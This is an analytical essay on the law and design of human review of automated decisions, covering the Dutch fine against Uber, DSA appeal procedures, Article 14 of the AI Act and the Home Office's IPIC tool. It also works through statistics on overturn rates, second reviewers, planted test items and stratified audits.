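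The Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 over decisions made earlier in the process. The case began in 2020, when the French human rights group Ligue des droits de l'Homme filed a complaint for more than 170 drivers. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from the French data protection regulator CNIL, the Dutch authority found no human intervention when Uber temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud, or when it temporarily or permanently deactivated them for low customer ratings.

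This differs from the 2023 judgment, where employees in Kraków had signed permanent account closures for fraud. A suspended driver earns nothing through Uber from the moment the software blocks the account, and so loses income before the review even begins. If a reviewer opens a case after three days and needs ten minutes to clear the driver, doubling the review time would lengthen the suspension by ten minutes, while halving the wait would shorten it by a day and a half.

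Uber told Reuters that it would appeal. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber said fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivation. Uber also called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only low-rating deactivations in a single year, whereas the case concerned incidents from 2018 to 2022 and included fraud suspensions. Ravia and Hammer (2026) write in their law firm note, *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation*, that Uber has since stopped the practices.

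Worker Info Exchange's Dutch foundation, WIE International, has started a collective action over how Uber sets drivers' pay and allocates rides. In its *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, the foundation claims that Uber's software makes these decisions without human involvement, in breach of Article 22. A preliminary report it commissioned estimates that 48% of drivers in a Dutch dataset came to earn less per hour, by an average of €7,508 a year. The court has not yet tested these claims. Human review of each decision would hardly be practical, because the software makes one for every ride.

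### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, British law treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it, a phrase that European courts and regulators had developed. Companies may make most significant decisions this way, with stricter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. A worker covered only by British law can therefore insist on these safeguards but usually can't object that the automation itself was unlawful.

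The phrase remains vague. Under the Act, anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, and ministers can add detail through regulations. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that a person's formal presence may be enough to avoid the safeguards even when software effectively makes the decision.

The paper examines systems that send uncertain predictions to a human reviewer and let confident ones through with a nominal check. Someone harmed by a confident mistake gets only the nominal check, even if the system may seem to involve people a good deal on average. If that check counts as meaningful, the person harmed also loses the right to demand a proper one.

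### Complaining to a platform, then to an outside body

The Digital Services Act takes a different approach to content moderation. A platform may remove a post automatically, as TikTok does with most of its removals, but a person must play some part if the user complains. The procedure has three stages:

1. Under Article 17, the platform sends a statement of reasons. It must describe the restriction and the facts behind it, identify the law or rule the user broke, disclose any use of automation and explain how to appeal.
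2. Under Article 20, the user has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, and the platform may not take it solely by automated means.
3. Under Article 21, the user can take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases.

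Users can skip the internal complaint and go straight to a dispute body or a court. The smallest companies are exempt from the last two stages.

Article 20 also covers people who reported a post that the platform then left up. Some missed violations can therefore get a second review that they otherwise could not.

"Not solely" has the same weakness in the Digital Services Act as in the GDPR. A platform could let software draft every answer and have one employee approve them in batches. Article 20 requires qualified staff, which helps, but it sets no review time and doesn't require the employee to read the language of the post. For example, a reviewer from Cairo who misunderstood a Moroccan joke the first time would probably misunderstand it again on appeal.

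The outside bodies provide a new reviewer, and platforms pay most of the costs. Users pay either nothing or a nominal fee, which they get back if they win. The bodies' decisions aren't binding, but platforms must engage in good faith, and the largest platforms must publish how often they carried out the outcome.

### Reversals on the merits and by default

The European Commission reported in early 2026 that EU users had challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal complaint systems since 2024, and that platforms had reversed about 30% of them, nearly 50 million. Far fewer people go to an outside body. By the Commission's count, these bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

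The gap may exist partly because some users are satisfied with the internal answer and others have never heard of the dispute bodies. Users also have less reason to continue once their post is no longer timely. Someone who posts about today's election gains little if the platform restores the post after a ruling 90 days later.

Dispute bodies sometimes reverse a platform's decision without reviewing the post. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, reported in 2025 that about three-quarters of its first 1,500 or so decisions had gone in the user's favour. The total included default decisions, which it makes for the user when the platform fails to supply the disputed post or account.

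Let $T$ be the share of all decisions that favour the user and $d$ the share that are defaults. The reversal rate among cases somebody actually examined is

$$M = \frac{T - d}{1 - d}$$

If three-quarters of decisions favour the user and half of all decisions are defaults, users win (0.75 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5, or 50%, of the cases decided on the merits. If 70% are defaults, they win about 17%. The same overall rate could therefore come from a platform that makes many mistakes or from one that seldom responds. Defaults are still worth counting because they show that a platform isn't cooperating, but they don't measure its reviewers' accuracy.

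Article 20 requires a "timely" answer to an internal complaint without setting a number of days, and platforms must report the median time they took. Because the median doesn't show how long the slowest half took, it can be low even when complaints that are hard to understand or in a language with few reviewers wait a very long time.

### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

Suppose a platform makes 10,000 decisions, of which 500 are wrong. People appeal 10% of the wrong decisions and 2% of the right ones, which produces 50 justified appeals and 190 unjustified ones. If the platform grants all the justified appeals and rejects the rest, the overturn rate is 50 ÷ 240, or 21%, while the error rate across all decisions is 5%. The other 450 wrong decisions stand because nobody appealed them.

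In general, if $e$ is the error rate, $a_w$ the share of wrong decisions that people appeal and $a_r$ the share of right ones, the overturn rate is

$$O = \frac{e\,a_w}{e\,a_w + (1-e)\,a_r}$$

provided that the appeal reviewers make no mistakes. The error rate equals the overturn rate only if people are equally likely to appeal right and wrong decisions. The platforms' average of 30% would then mean that 30% of decisions were wrong. If people were five times as likely to appeal a wrong decision, the same overturn rate would imply an error rate of about 8%, and if they were 20 times as likely, about 2%. Nobody can choose between these without knowing how people decide whether to appeal.

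A change in the overturn rate can mislead as well. These variations start from the same 10,000 decisions and 500 errors:

| Situation | Appeals | Reversals | Overturn rate | Original errors that stand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 240 | 50 | 21% | 450 |
| Easier appeals: people appeal 40% of wrong decisions and 20% of right ones | 2,100 | 200 | 9.5% | 300 |
| Careless appeal review: staff reverse 80% of wrong decisions and 10% of right ones | 240 | 59 | 25% | 460 |

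Making it easier to appeal corrects four times as many errors but cuts the overturn rate by more than half. The rate falls even though the platform has become neither more accurate nor less willing to admit mistakes. Careless review of appeals raises the rate, but it leaves more errors in place and reverses 19 correct decisions.

Making appeals easier adds to reviewers' work. At five minutes each, 2,100 appeals take 175 hours to review, compared with 20 hours for 240, so without more staff the platform may lose some of the benefit.

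### Who appeals

An appeal takes time, some confidence in writing and an idea of what went wrong. People differ in all of these, so uncorrected errors are unlikely to be spread evenly among them.

Suppose a platform makes 5,000 decisions about posts in a widely used language, of which 200 are wrong, and 5,000 about posts in a smaller language, of which 300 are wrong. Speakers of the larger language appeal 20% of the wrong decisions and speakers of the smaller one 4%. If all these appeals succeed, the platform reverses 40 decisions in the larger language and 12 in the smaller one. A manager who counted reversals would send extra reviewers to the larger language, although more errors remain in the smaller one (288, compared with 160).

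The Digital Services Act only partly addresses language barriers. A dispute body can be certified even if it works in just one of the EU's official languages. Someone who posts in Arabic or Kurdish may have to argue in German or French about a phrase that the body's staff cannot read. The statement of reasons must be clear, but a user who doesn't read its language well may not realise that they can appeal.

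Money and organisation matter more in court. The App Drivers & Couriers Union claimed that over 1,000 drivers had faced wrongful fraud accusations, according to Ropes & Gray. Four drivers took part in the deactivation case that reached the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, supported by a union, a campaign group and a specialist lawyer. Others may have stayed out of the case because they had found new work, could not wait for a ruling, or had committed fraud.

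Both laws let people authorise a non-profit organisation to act for them, as the French drivers did. This helps people who wouldn't complain alone. It also changes who appears in the statistics, since organisations tend to pick cases that they can prove and that affect many members.

A right to request human review after a decision mainly protects the people who use it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) found such a right in 12 of the 19 policies it examined that restrict solely automated decisions. The same selection problem arises when AI companies ban users, because most banned users never appeal.

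### What Article 14 of the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies before anyone complains. Article 14 requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include credit scoring and decisions on hiring, managing or dismissing workers, so the category would probably cover an AI system that recommends closing a driver's account. The high-risk list does not include ordinary content moderation.

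The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They should also "remain aware" of automation bias, which Article 14 mentions by name. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. These requirements come close to the four-part test for human involvement under the GDPR, but they too set no minimum review time.

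*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that the effective oversight required by Article 14 could protect people better than Article 22 does. The natural reading of Article 22 requires a person to take part in each decision, which someone who clicks "approve" every time technically does. A person who monitors the whole system and switches it off after noticing too many accusations against drivers in one city may prevent more wrongful actions than two employees who sign each accusation.

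The duty on automation bias is less convincing. Awareness doesn't ensure people resist a bad suggestion. In the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, participants with a discriminatory AI discriminated despite having been warned about it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* also points out that Articles 14 and 26 divide responsibility between the developer and the organisation using the system. A developer might add a warning to the screen while the employer sets a quota that leaves no time to act on it. The paper concludes that, given the SCHUFA ruling, a company can comply with both articles and still make an automated decision under Article 22.

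Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply to police, border, migration or asylum work where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception could cover some of the matches with the most serious consequences.

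Most of the rule's protection against mistaken matches depends on the two people checking separately. If each person wrongly confirms 5% of mistaken matches and their errors are independent, both will confirm only 0.25%. If the second person sees the first one's verdict and adopts it, the figure stays at 5%. Independence is hard to achieve even with separate screens, because the same resemblance may mislead both people. The rule also causes some correct matches to be missed. If each person recognises 95% of correct matches and they check independently, both will confirm about 90%.

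Article 14 does not yet apply. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Drivers should get help sooner from the EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states must write into national law by 2 December 2026. It requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can also ask for an explanation and a review, and the platform must reply to a review request within two weeks.

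## Review designs that reduce errors and reveal them

European law requires human involvement in many decisions about workers and users, but it gives little detail on how a company should set up the review. A company can change how long reviewers have, what they see and how much work each answer requires. It can also use second reviewers, test items and audits to find the errors that remain. Most of the evidence on these designs comes from experiments with volunteers, so it is uncertain how well they work in a busy queue.

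### Time budgets set by difficulty

Instead of one limit for every item, a company could take time from the easy items and give it to the hard ones. Bartolucci and Vivo's model, in which the chance of an error falls exponentially with review time, can show what it might gain. Suppose a reviewer has 100 minutes for 80 easy items and 20 hard ones. Without any review, 10% of the easy items and 40% of the hard ones would end in an error. Each minute of review removes 95% of the remaining errors on easy items but only 39% on hard ones. With one minute per item, the expected number of errors is

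$$80 \times 0.10 \times e^{-3} + 20 \times 0.40 \times e^{-0.5} \approx 5.3$$

With half a minute for each easy item and three minutes for each hard one, the work still takes 100 minutes, but the expected number is

$$80 \times 0.10 \times e^{-1.5} + 20 \times 0.40 \times e^{-1.5} \approx 3.6$$

Total errors fall by about a third. But errors on the easy items rise from 0.4 to 1.8, so a few people lose out because their case looked simple.

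The company also has to sort the items correctly, and Davidson's results suggest that software may do this poorly for individual posts. If the software labelled half of the hard items as easy, the reviewer would finish in 75 minutes and make about 5.8 errors, more than if every item got equal time. The company could let reviewers spend the spare 25 minutes on items that turn out harder than expected, as long as its targets allow for this.

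These numbers only illustrate the mechanism. Neither Davidson nor Swaroop and colleagues compared budgets of this kind with a uniform limit.

### Arguments for and against the flag

A flag usually comes with one verdict and perhaps a reason for it. The computer scientist Tim Miller has proposed evaluative AI, in which the software instead presents evidence for and against several answers and recommends none. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) compared this display with a conventional recommendation.

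The study's 450 participants lived in Germany and used a mock version of Facebook's form for reporting illegal content. Each person looked through 12 posts, two of which broke German criminal law, for example by inciting hatred or offering drugs. For each illegal post, they had to choose the provision it broke, give reasons and propose what the platform should do.

The researchers randomly assigned 450 people to three equal groups. The first group worked without AI. The second saw one provision already highlighted, with a short rationale. The third saw arguments for and against the candidate provisions, with nothing highlighted. Both AI groups got correct help on one illegal post and misleading help on the other. When the help was misleading, the third group saw stronger arguments for the same wrong provision that was highlighted for the second group.

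| Result | One recommendation | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Right provision when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Right provision when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The for-and-against display prevented many errors when the AI was wrong. It may also have caused a few when the AI was right, although that 4.7-point difference could be chance. The evidence that it slowed people down is borderline. Taking the accuracy figures at face value, and writing $c$ for the share of cases in which the AI is right, the for-and-against display does better overall when

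$$0.820\,c + 0.740\,(1-c) > 0.867\,c + 0.460\,(1-c)$$

This holds if the AI is right less than about 86% of the time.

The display helped most when the wrong provision was legally close to the right one. When the AI suggested an irrelevant one, people who saw a single recommendation were more likely to notice the mistake on their own.

It isn't clear which part of the design caused the improvement. The conventional display highlighted an answer in advance and gave reasons only for that answer, while the evaluative one did neither. A company could try just removing the highlight. That would be cheaper than generating arguments, and the display would be quicker to read.

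A bigger obstacle to applying the result to review queues is that every misleading suggestion named the wrong law for a post that really was illegal. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the display helps a reviewer clear a harmless post, which is the most common task when flag precision is low. Sekwenz and colleagues also excluded some people for reporting harmless posts, so the study is less informative about false accusations.

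Choosing the right law didn't make people more lenient. When the AI suggested an overly broad provision, 92% of those shown the for-and-against display chose a severe measure such as removal, compared with 82% of those shown one recommendation, though that difference could be chance. Two trained coders rated the quality of people's written reasons about equally in all three groups.

Participants spent three to four minutes on each report and completed only a couple. A moderator with 36 seconds per post could not read arguments about several provisions. Sekwenz and colleagues suggest showing the display only when the model is unsure or the person disagrees with it. This would save time, but reviewers would not see the display when the model was confident but wrong and they found its answer plausible.

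### Equal effort to accept or reject

The amount of work each answer creates can also influence reviewers, as it did when Beck and colleagues made people type a correction for every suggestion they rejected.

An immigration tool used by the British Home Office may have a similar effect. Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) applies rules to people's records and recommends which immigration action an official should consider next. The official accepts or rejects the recommendation. According to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, officials must explain a rejection but not an acceptance, and they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

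The campaign group bases this on partly blacked-out internal documents that it obtained from the Home Office after a year of freedom-of-information requests. Lawyers for people in the immigration system gave a consistent account in a later statement published by Privacy International. They said officials sometimes accept IPIC recommendations without giving reasons, and that the lawyers had seen no evidence that the people affected knew about the tool.

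The Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's regulator for data protection and freedom of information, that it encourages staff to reject inappropriate recommendations and sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them (*Decision notice*, 2024). Accepting a recommendation does not by itself trigger the action, because an official still has to enter it in the main casework system. The department also said that a person reviews every recommendation where a decision would affect a migrant.

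These assurances don't settle the complaint about effort, because an official who is free to reject a recommendation may still find it quicker to accept it. The extra casework step partly answers the complaint, since accepting then creates work too, but an official can enter an action in a second system without looking at the case again. The ICO accepted the Home Office's description of IPIC, but it was ruling on whether the department could withhold parts of the documents and did not test how carefully officials reviewed recommendations.

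The two sides also disagree about what IPIC does. The Home Office says IPIC only helps decide which case an official should work on next, and does not recommend whether to grant bail or approve an application. Privacy International says the training materials mention bail conditions, deportations and cases under the EU Settlement Scheme, which allows EU citizens who lived in Britain before Brexit to stay. In August 2025 the group complained to the regulator that "design nudges" in IPIC and a second tool led officials to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. The second tool recommends whether someone on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag, and officials used it in more than 1,700 reviews over 80 days in 2023, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement*.

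Suppose an official handles 200 recommendations a day, 20 of them wrong, and must spend two minutes explaining each rejection in writing. Rejecting all 20 would take 40 minutes longer than accepting them. Writing the same explanation for every decision would take 400 minutes, more than a six-hour day, while giving a 20-second reason for each would take about 67 minutes.

It is reasonable to ask officials to explain rejections, because the explanations show where a rule goes wrong. Asking for a short reason for every answer would keep that benefit and also give people something to appeal against, but busy reviewers may pick the same stock reason each time. Asking them to mark the fact in the file that supports their answer would make this harder.

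The imbalance can also favour misses, as when a moderator has to select a policy and write a note to remove a post but can dismiss the flag with one click.

### Independent second review

If two reviewers each miss 20% of harmful items and their errors are independent, both will miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If both follow the same misleading cue, such as a low risk score on the screen, they may miss exactly the same items, and the joint rate will be 20%. In general, with an individual miss rate $m$ and a correlation $r$ between the two reviewers' errors,

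$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + r\,m(1-m)$$

If the correlation is 0.5, both reviewers miss 12%, so the second catches only half as many of the first one's misses as an independent reviewer would.

The benefit also depends on what happens when reviewers disagree. In the earlier example, a queue receives 900 correct flags and 9,990 mistaken ones a day. Suppose each reviewer wrongly dismisses 20% of the correct flags and wrongly confirms 5% of the mistaken ones, and that their errors are independent:

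| Rule | Correct flags wrongly dismissed | Wrongful actions | Reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 180 | 500 | 10,900 |
| Either of two can confirm | 36 | 974 | 20,600 |
| Both must confirm | 324 | 25 | 12,100 |
| A third reviewer settles disagreements | 94 | 72 | 23,000 |

Requiring two people to confirm a flag adds just 11% to the number of reviews, because only the flags that the first reviewer confirms need a second look. It prevents nearly all the wrongful actions but lets many more harmful items through. That could be a good trade before closing a driver's account, but it would be a poor one for threats of violence, where a company might prefer to pay for a third reviewer.

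However, a second reviewer who sees only confirmed flags knows the first verdict without being told. The company can hide that verdict by mixing in some items that the first reviewer dismissed.

Reviewers who don't know each other's verdicts can still share training, a gap in knowledge or, as apparently happened in Nick van Terheyden's appeal to Cigna, a bad rule. A second reviewer with different knowledge or a different background may help more than another member of the same team.

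### Planted test items and rare targets

A reviewer who dismisses nearly every flag may start to overlook the few that matter. Researchers who study baggage screening call this the rare-target effect, or prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did.

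Wolfe and colleagues concluded in a 2007 follow-up that people had not become worse at seeing the targets. They had started to demand more evidence before saying that one was there. This can be reasonable. If $\pi$ is the share of items that are harmful, someone who wants to make as few errors as possible should confirm a flag only when the evidence is at least

$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

times as likely to come from a harmful item as from a harmless one. The figure is 1 when half of the items are harmful, about 11 in a queue with 8% precision and 99 when 1% are harmful. But this treats both errors as equally bad. If a miss does 100 times as much damage as a false alarm, the threshold at 1% should be about 1 again.

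Some of the misses may be slips. In 2007 Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found that volunteers missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct their previous answer, although later experiments by Wolfe's group still found many misses in harder images. An undo button is easy to add, and this evidence suggests it should let reviewers reverse both acceptances and rejections. According to Privacy International, IPIC gives officials less time to undo an acceptance than a rejection.

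Airports deal with rare targets partly by using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and afterwards tells the screener whether the bag contained a test. A company could similarly add items with known answers to its review queue. This would show how often reviewers miss harmful items and, if there were enough tests, keep reviewers used to finding them.

Measuring how often reviewers miss harmful items takes few test items. If a reviewer gets 50 harmful test items in a month and misses 10, the estimated miss rate is 20%, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 34%. That interval is too wide to rank reviewers with similar scores. Giving 50 test items to each of 31 reviewers would use 1,550 items, less than 0.5% of the monthly workload in the example, and would narrow the interval around a 20% team miss rate to about 18% to 22%.

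Making harmful items more common takes much more work. To raise their share from 8% to 20%, the company would have to add about 1,600 harmful test items a day, increasing the workload by 15%. Raising it to 50% would take about 9,100 test items a day, an 83% increase. Short practice sessions could provide some of the benefit with less work. In the 2007 experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, brief periods with many targets and full feedback helped people keep finding targets when they became rare again.

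More vigilance can also lead to more wrongful actions. Suppose the tests cut the share of correct flags that reviewers dismiss from 30% to 15%, but raise the share of mistaken flags they confirm from 2% to 4%. Reviewers in the example would catch 135 more harmful items a day and confirm 200 more mistaken flags. Searching luggage differs from reading a conversation, so the tests may have a larger or smaller effect on text review.

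Test items should represent whichever error is hard to see. When almost every flag in a queue is right, that error is the mistaken flag, so an insurer would plant claims that the software has marked for denial but that the medical file supports. Companies tend to have known answers for old or obvious cases, and tests built from these will make reviewers look better than they are. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests. Planted threats need a safeguard that stops them from reaching the police, and disturbing test items would add to the large amount of such material that moderators already see.

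Test items known to be harmful can also show whether two reviewers make errors independently. If each reviewer misses 20 of 100 such items and their errors are independent, both should miss about four of the same items. If they have 15 misses in common, something is misleading both of them.

### Random audits and small groups

Test items measure how reviewers perform on cases the company has chosen. To find out how often they are wrong about real cases, someone has to check a random sample of their decisions.

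Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 dismissed items and finds that reviewers should have confirmed three. The estimated error rate is 0.3%, with a 95% interval of about 0.06% to 0.9%. If the company dismisses 100,000 items a month, that interval corresponds to about 60 to 900 misses a month.

A low average can hide a problem in a small group. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 items concern one group, such as speakers of a particular language, and the auditor finds no errors among them. The largest error rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

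$$(1-p)^{50} = 0.05$$

which gives a $p$ of about 6%. So the audit can't rule out that reviewers are wrong about this group 20 times as often as the overall estimate suggests. A handy approximation for a sample of $n$ items without errors is $3/n$, which means that lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 items from the group.

Stratified sampling makes sure those items are there. The company divides the decisions into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 dismissed items concern the group. The auditor checks 300 of them and 700 of the rest:

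| Stratum | Dismissed items | Audited | Errors found | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group | 5,000 | 300 | 6 | 2.0% |
| Everyone else | 95,000 | 700 | 2 | 0.29% |

Dividing eight errors by 1,000 would give 0.8%, which exaggerates the overall rate because the group makes up 30% of the sample and only 5% of the items. Weighting each stratum by its true size gives

$$0.05 \times 2.0\% + 0.95 \times 0.29\% \approx 0.37\%$$

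The audit now shows both a low overall rate and a much higher one for the group. An ordinary sample with 50 items from the group would have contained no errors among those items 36% of the time. Stratifying makes the estimate for everyone else less precise unless the company runs a bigger audit. The company also needs to know which items belong to the group. It can usually record the language of a post, but it may not know a person's ethnicity and may have good reasons not to collect it.

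Auditors make mistakes too, and these matter a lot when real errors are rare. If an auditor wrongly objects to 1% of correct dismissals, an audit of 1,000 items will produce about ten false objections, more than three times the number of real errors in the first example. A second, more careful check of the auditor's objections would remove most of the false ones with little extra work. Errors that the auditor overlooks are harder to fix, especially if the auditor can't read the language any better than the reviewer.

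Auditing dismissed flags also can't find harmful outputs that the software never flagged. In the running example, about 989,000 outputs a day go unflagged, and 100 of them are harmful. An auditor would have to read almost 30,000 at random to find three, which would take nearly 500 hours at a minute each. Sampling more heavily from outputs that scored just below the flagging threshold would find more harmful ones per hour, but the audit would still need to include some low-scoring outputs to catch harmful ones that the classifier scored far too low.

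The Home Office says it checks all of IPIC's data and rules once a year, using a random sample from a feature or rule. Its published description, quoted by the ICO, doesn't give a sample size or an error rate. A yearly check could leave a faulty rule in use for months. To check what officials do with the rules, the Home Office would also have to decide a sample of accepted and rejected recommendations again.

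### The record an appeal needs

Audits find patterns, but they will miss most individual mistakes, so people still need a way to challenge a decision. An appeal reviewer can do little with a record that contains only a confirmed flag and a date. A useful record would include the following:

| Part of the record | What the company should keep | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| The flag | The rule or score, the software version and the data it used | Whether a wrong fact or a bad rule caused the flag |
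| What the reviewer saw | The messages, documents, translations and scores on the screen | Whether the reviewer lacked relevant evidence |
| Review time | How long each document was open, separate from waiting time | Whether a real check was possible |
| Reasons | The facts and the rule behind the answer, whether the reviewer confirmed or dismissed the flag | What the person has to answer |
| Second decision | Who reconsidered the case, what they could change and what they did | Whether the appeal was more than a formality |

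Keeping a record of what the first reviewer saw matters because the complete file can mislead an appeal reviewer. If the file contains a document that clears the person, the appeal reviewer may assume the first reviewer read it and found it unconvincing, when it never appeared on the first reviewer's screen.

The second decision-maker should have had no part in the first decision and should be able to reverse it without the first reviewer's permission. This person could form a view from the evidence before reading the first reviewer's reasons, to avoid simply following the earlier verdict. Reversing the decision should undo its effects, for example by restoring the account or paying the claim. If a bad rule caused the error, the company should look for other people who lost out because of it, since most of them won't have appealed.

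A wrong record needs correcting too, or the software may flag the same person again. Privacy International warns that IPIC could recommend action against the wrong people because immigration records have already listed thousands of individuals with incorrect names, photographs or immigration status. Correcting records was hard in Helios, a separate border watchlist system that the Home Office introduced in October 2024. Users could not amend records themselves and had to report mistakes to whoever owned the original data, but the department had set up no dedicated way to do so. It also told staff to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it almost impossible to identify the record that needed changing, according to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*.

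In the first ten days, staff sent 87 correction requests to a team that could no longer change the records. According to the ICO, a temporary reporting system began in October 2025. By March 2026 staff had used it to report more than 6,500 problems, and the Home Office had removed about 5,000 incorrect records. The ICO found that the Home Office had broken the rules on accuracy and that people could have been wrongly detained for extra checks. An appeal reviewer in such a system might agree that a record was wrong but be unable to stop the next officer from relying on it.

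Companies and governments may object that a detailed record would help people cheat. The Home Office argued that knowing how IPIC sets priorities would let people make their cases look unimportant, and the ICO accepted this as a reason to withhold parts of the documents. Privacy International replied that a general description of the recommendations would not reveal how the tool produces them. An appeal record can be narrower than either the documents or a general description, because it only has to show one person which facts counted in their case. Many such records together might still reveal a rule, so an independent appeal reviewer may sometimes need to see more than the person appealing.

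The records would contain private messages, medical files and details of how individual employees work, so companies should limit who can see them and eventually delete them. But companies have to keep them for longer than the time allowed for appeals. Users in the EU have at least six months to complain, so a platform that erased its records after three months would leave little to examine in many of those complaints.
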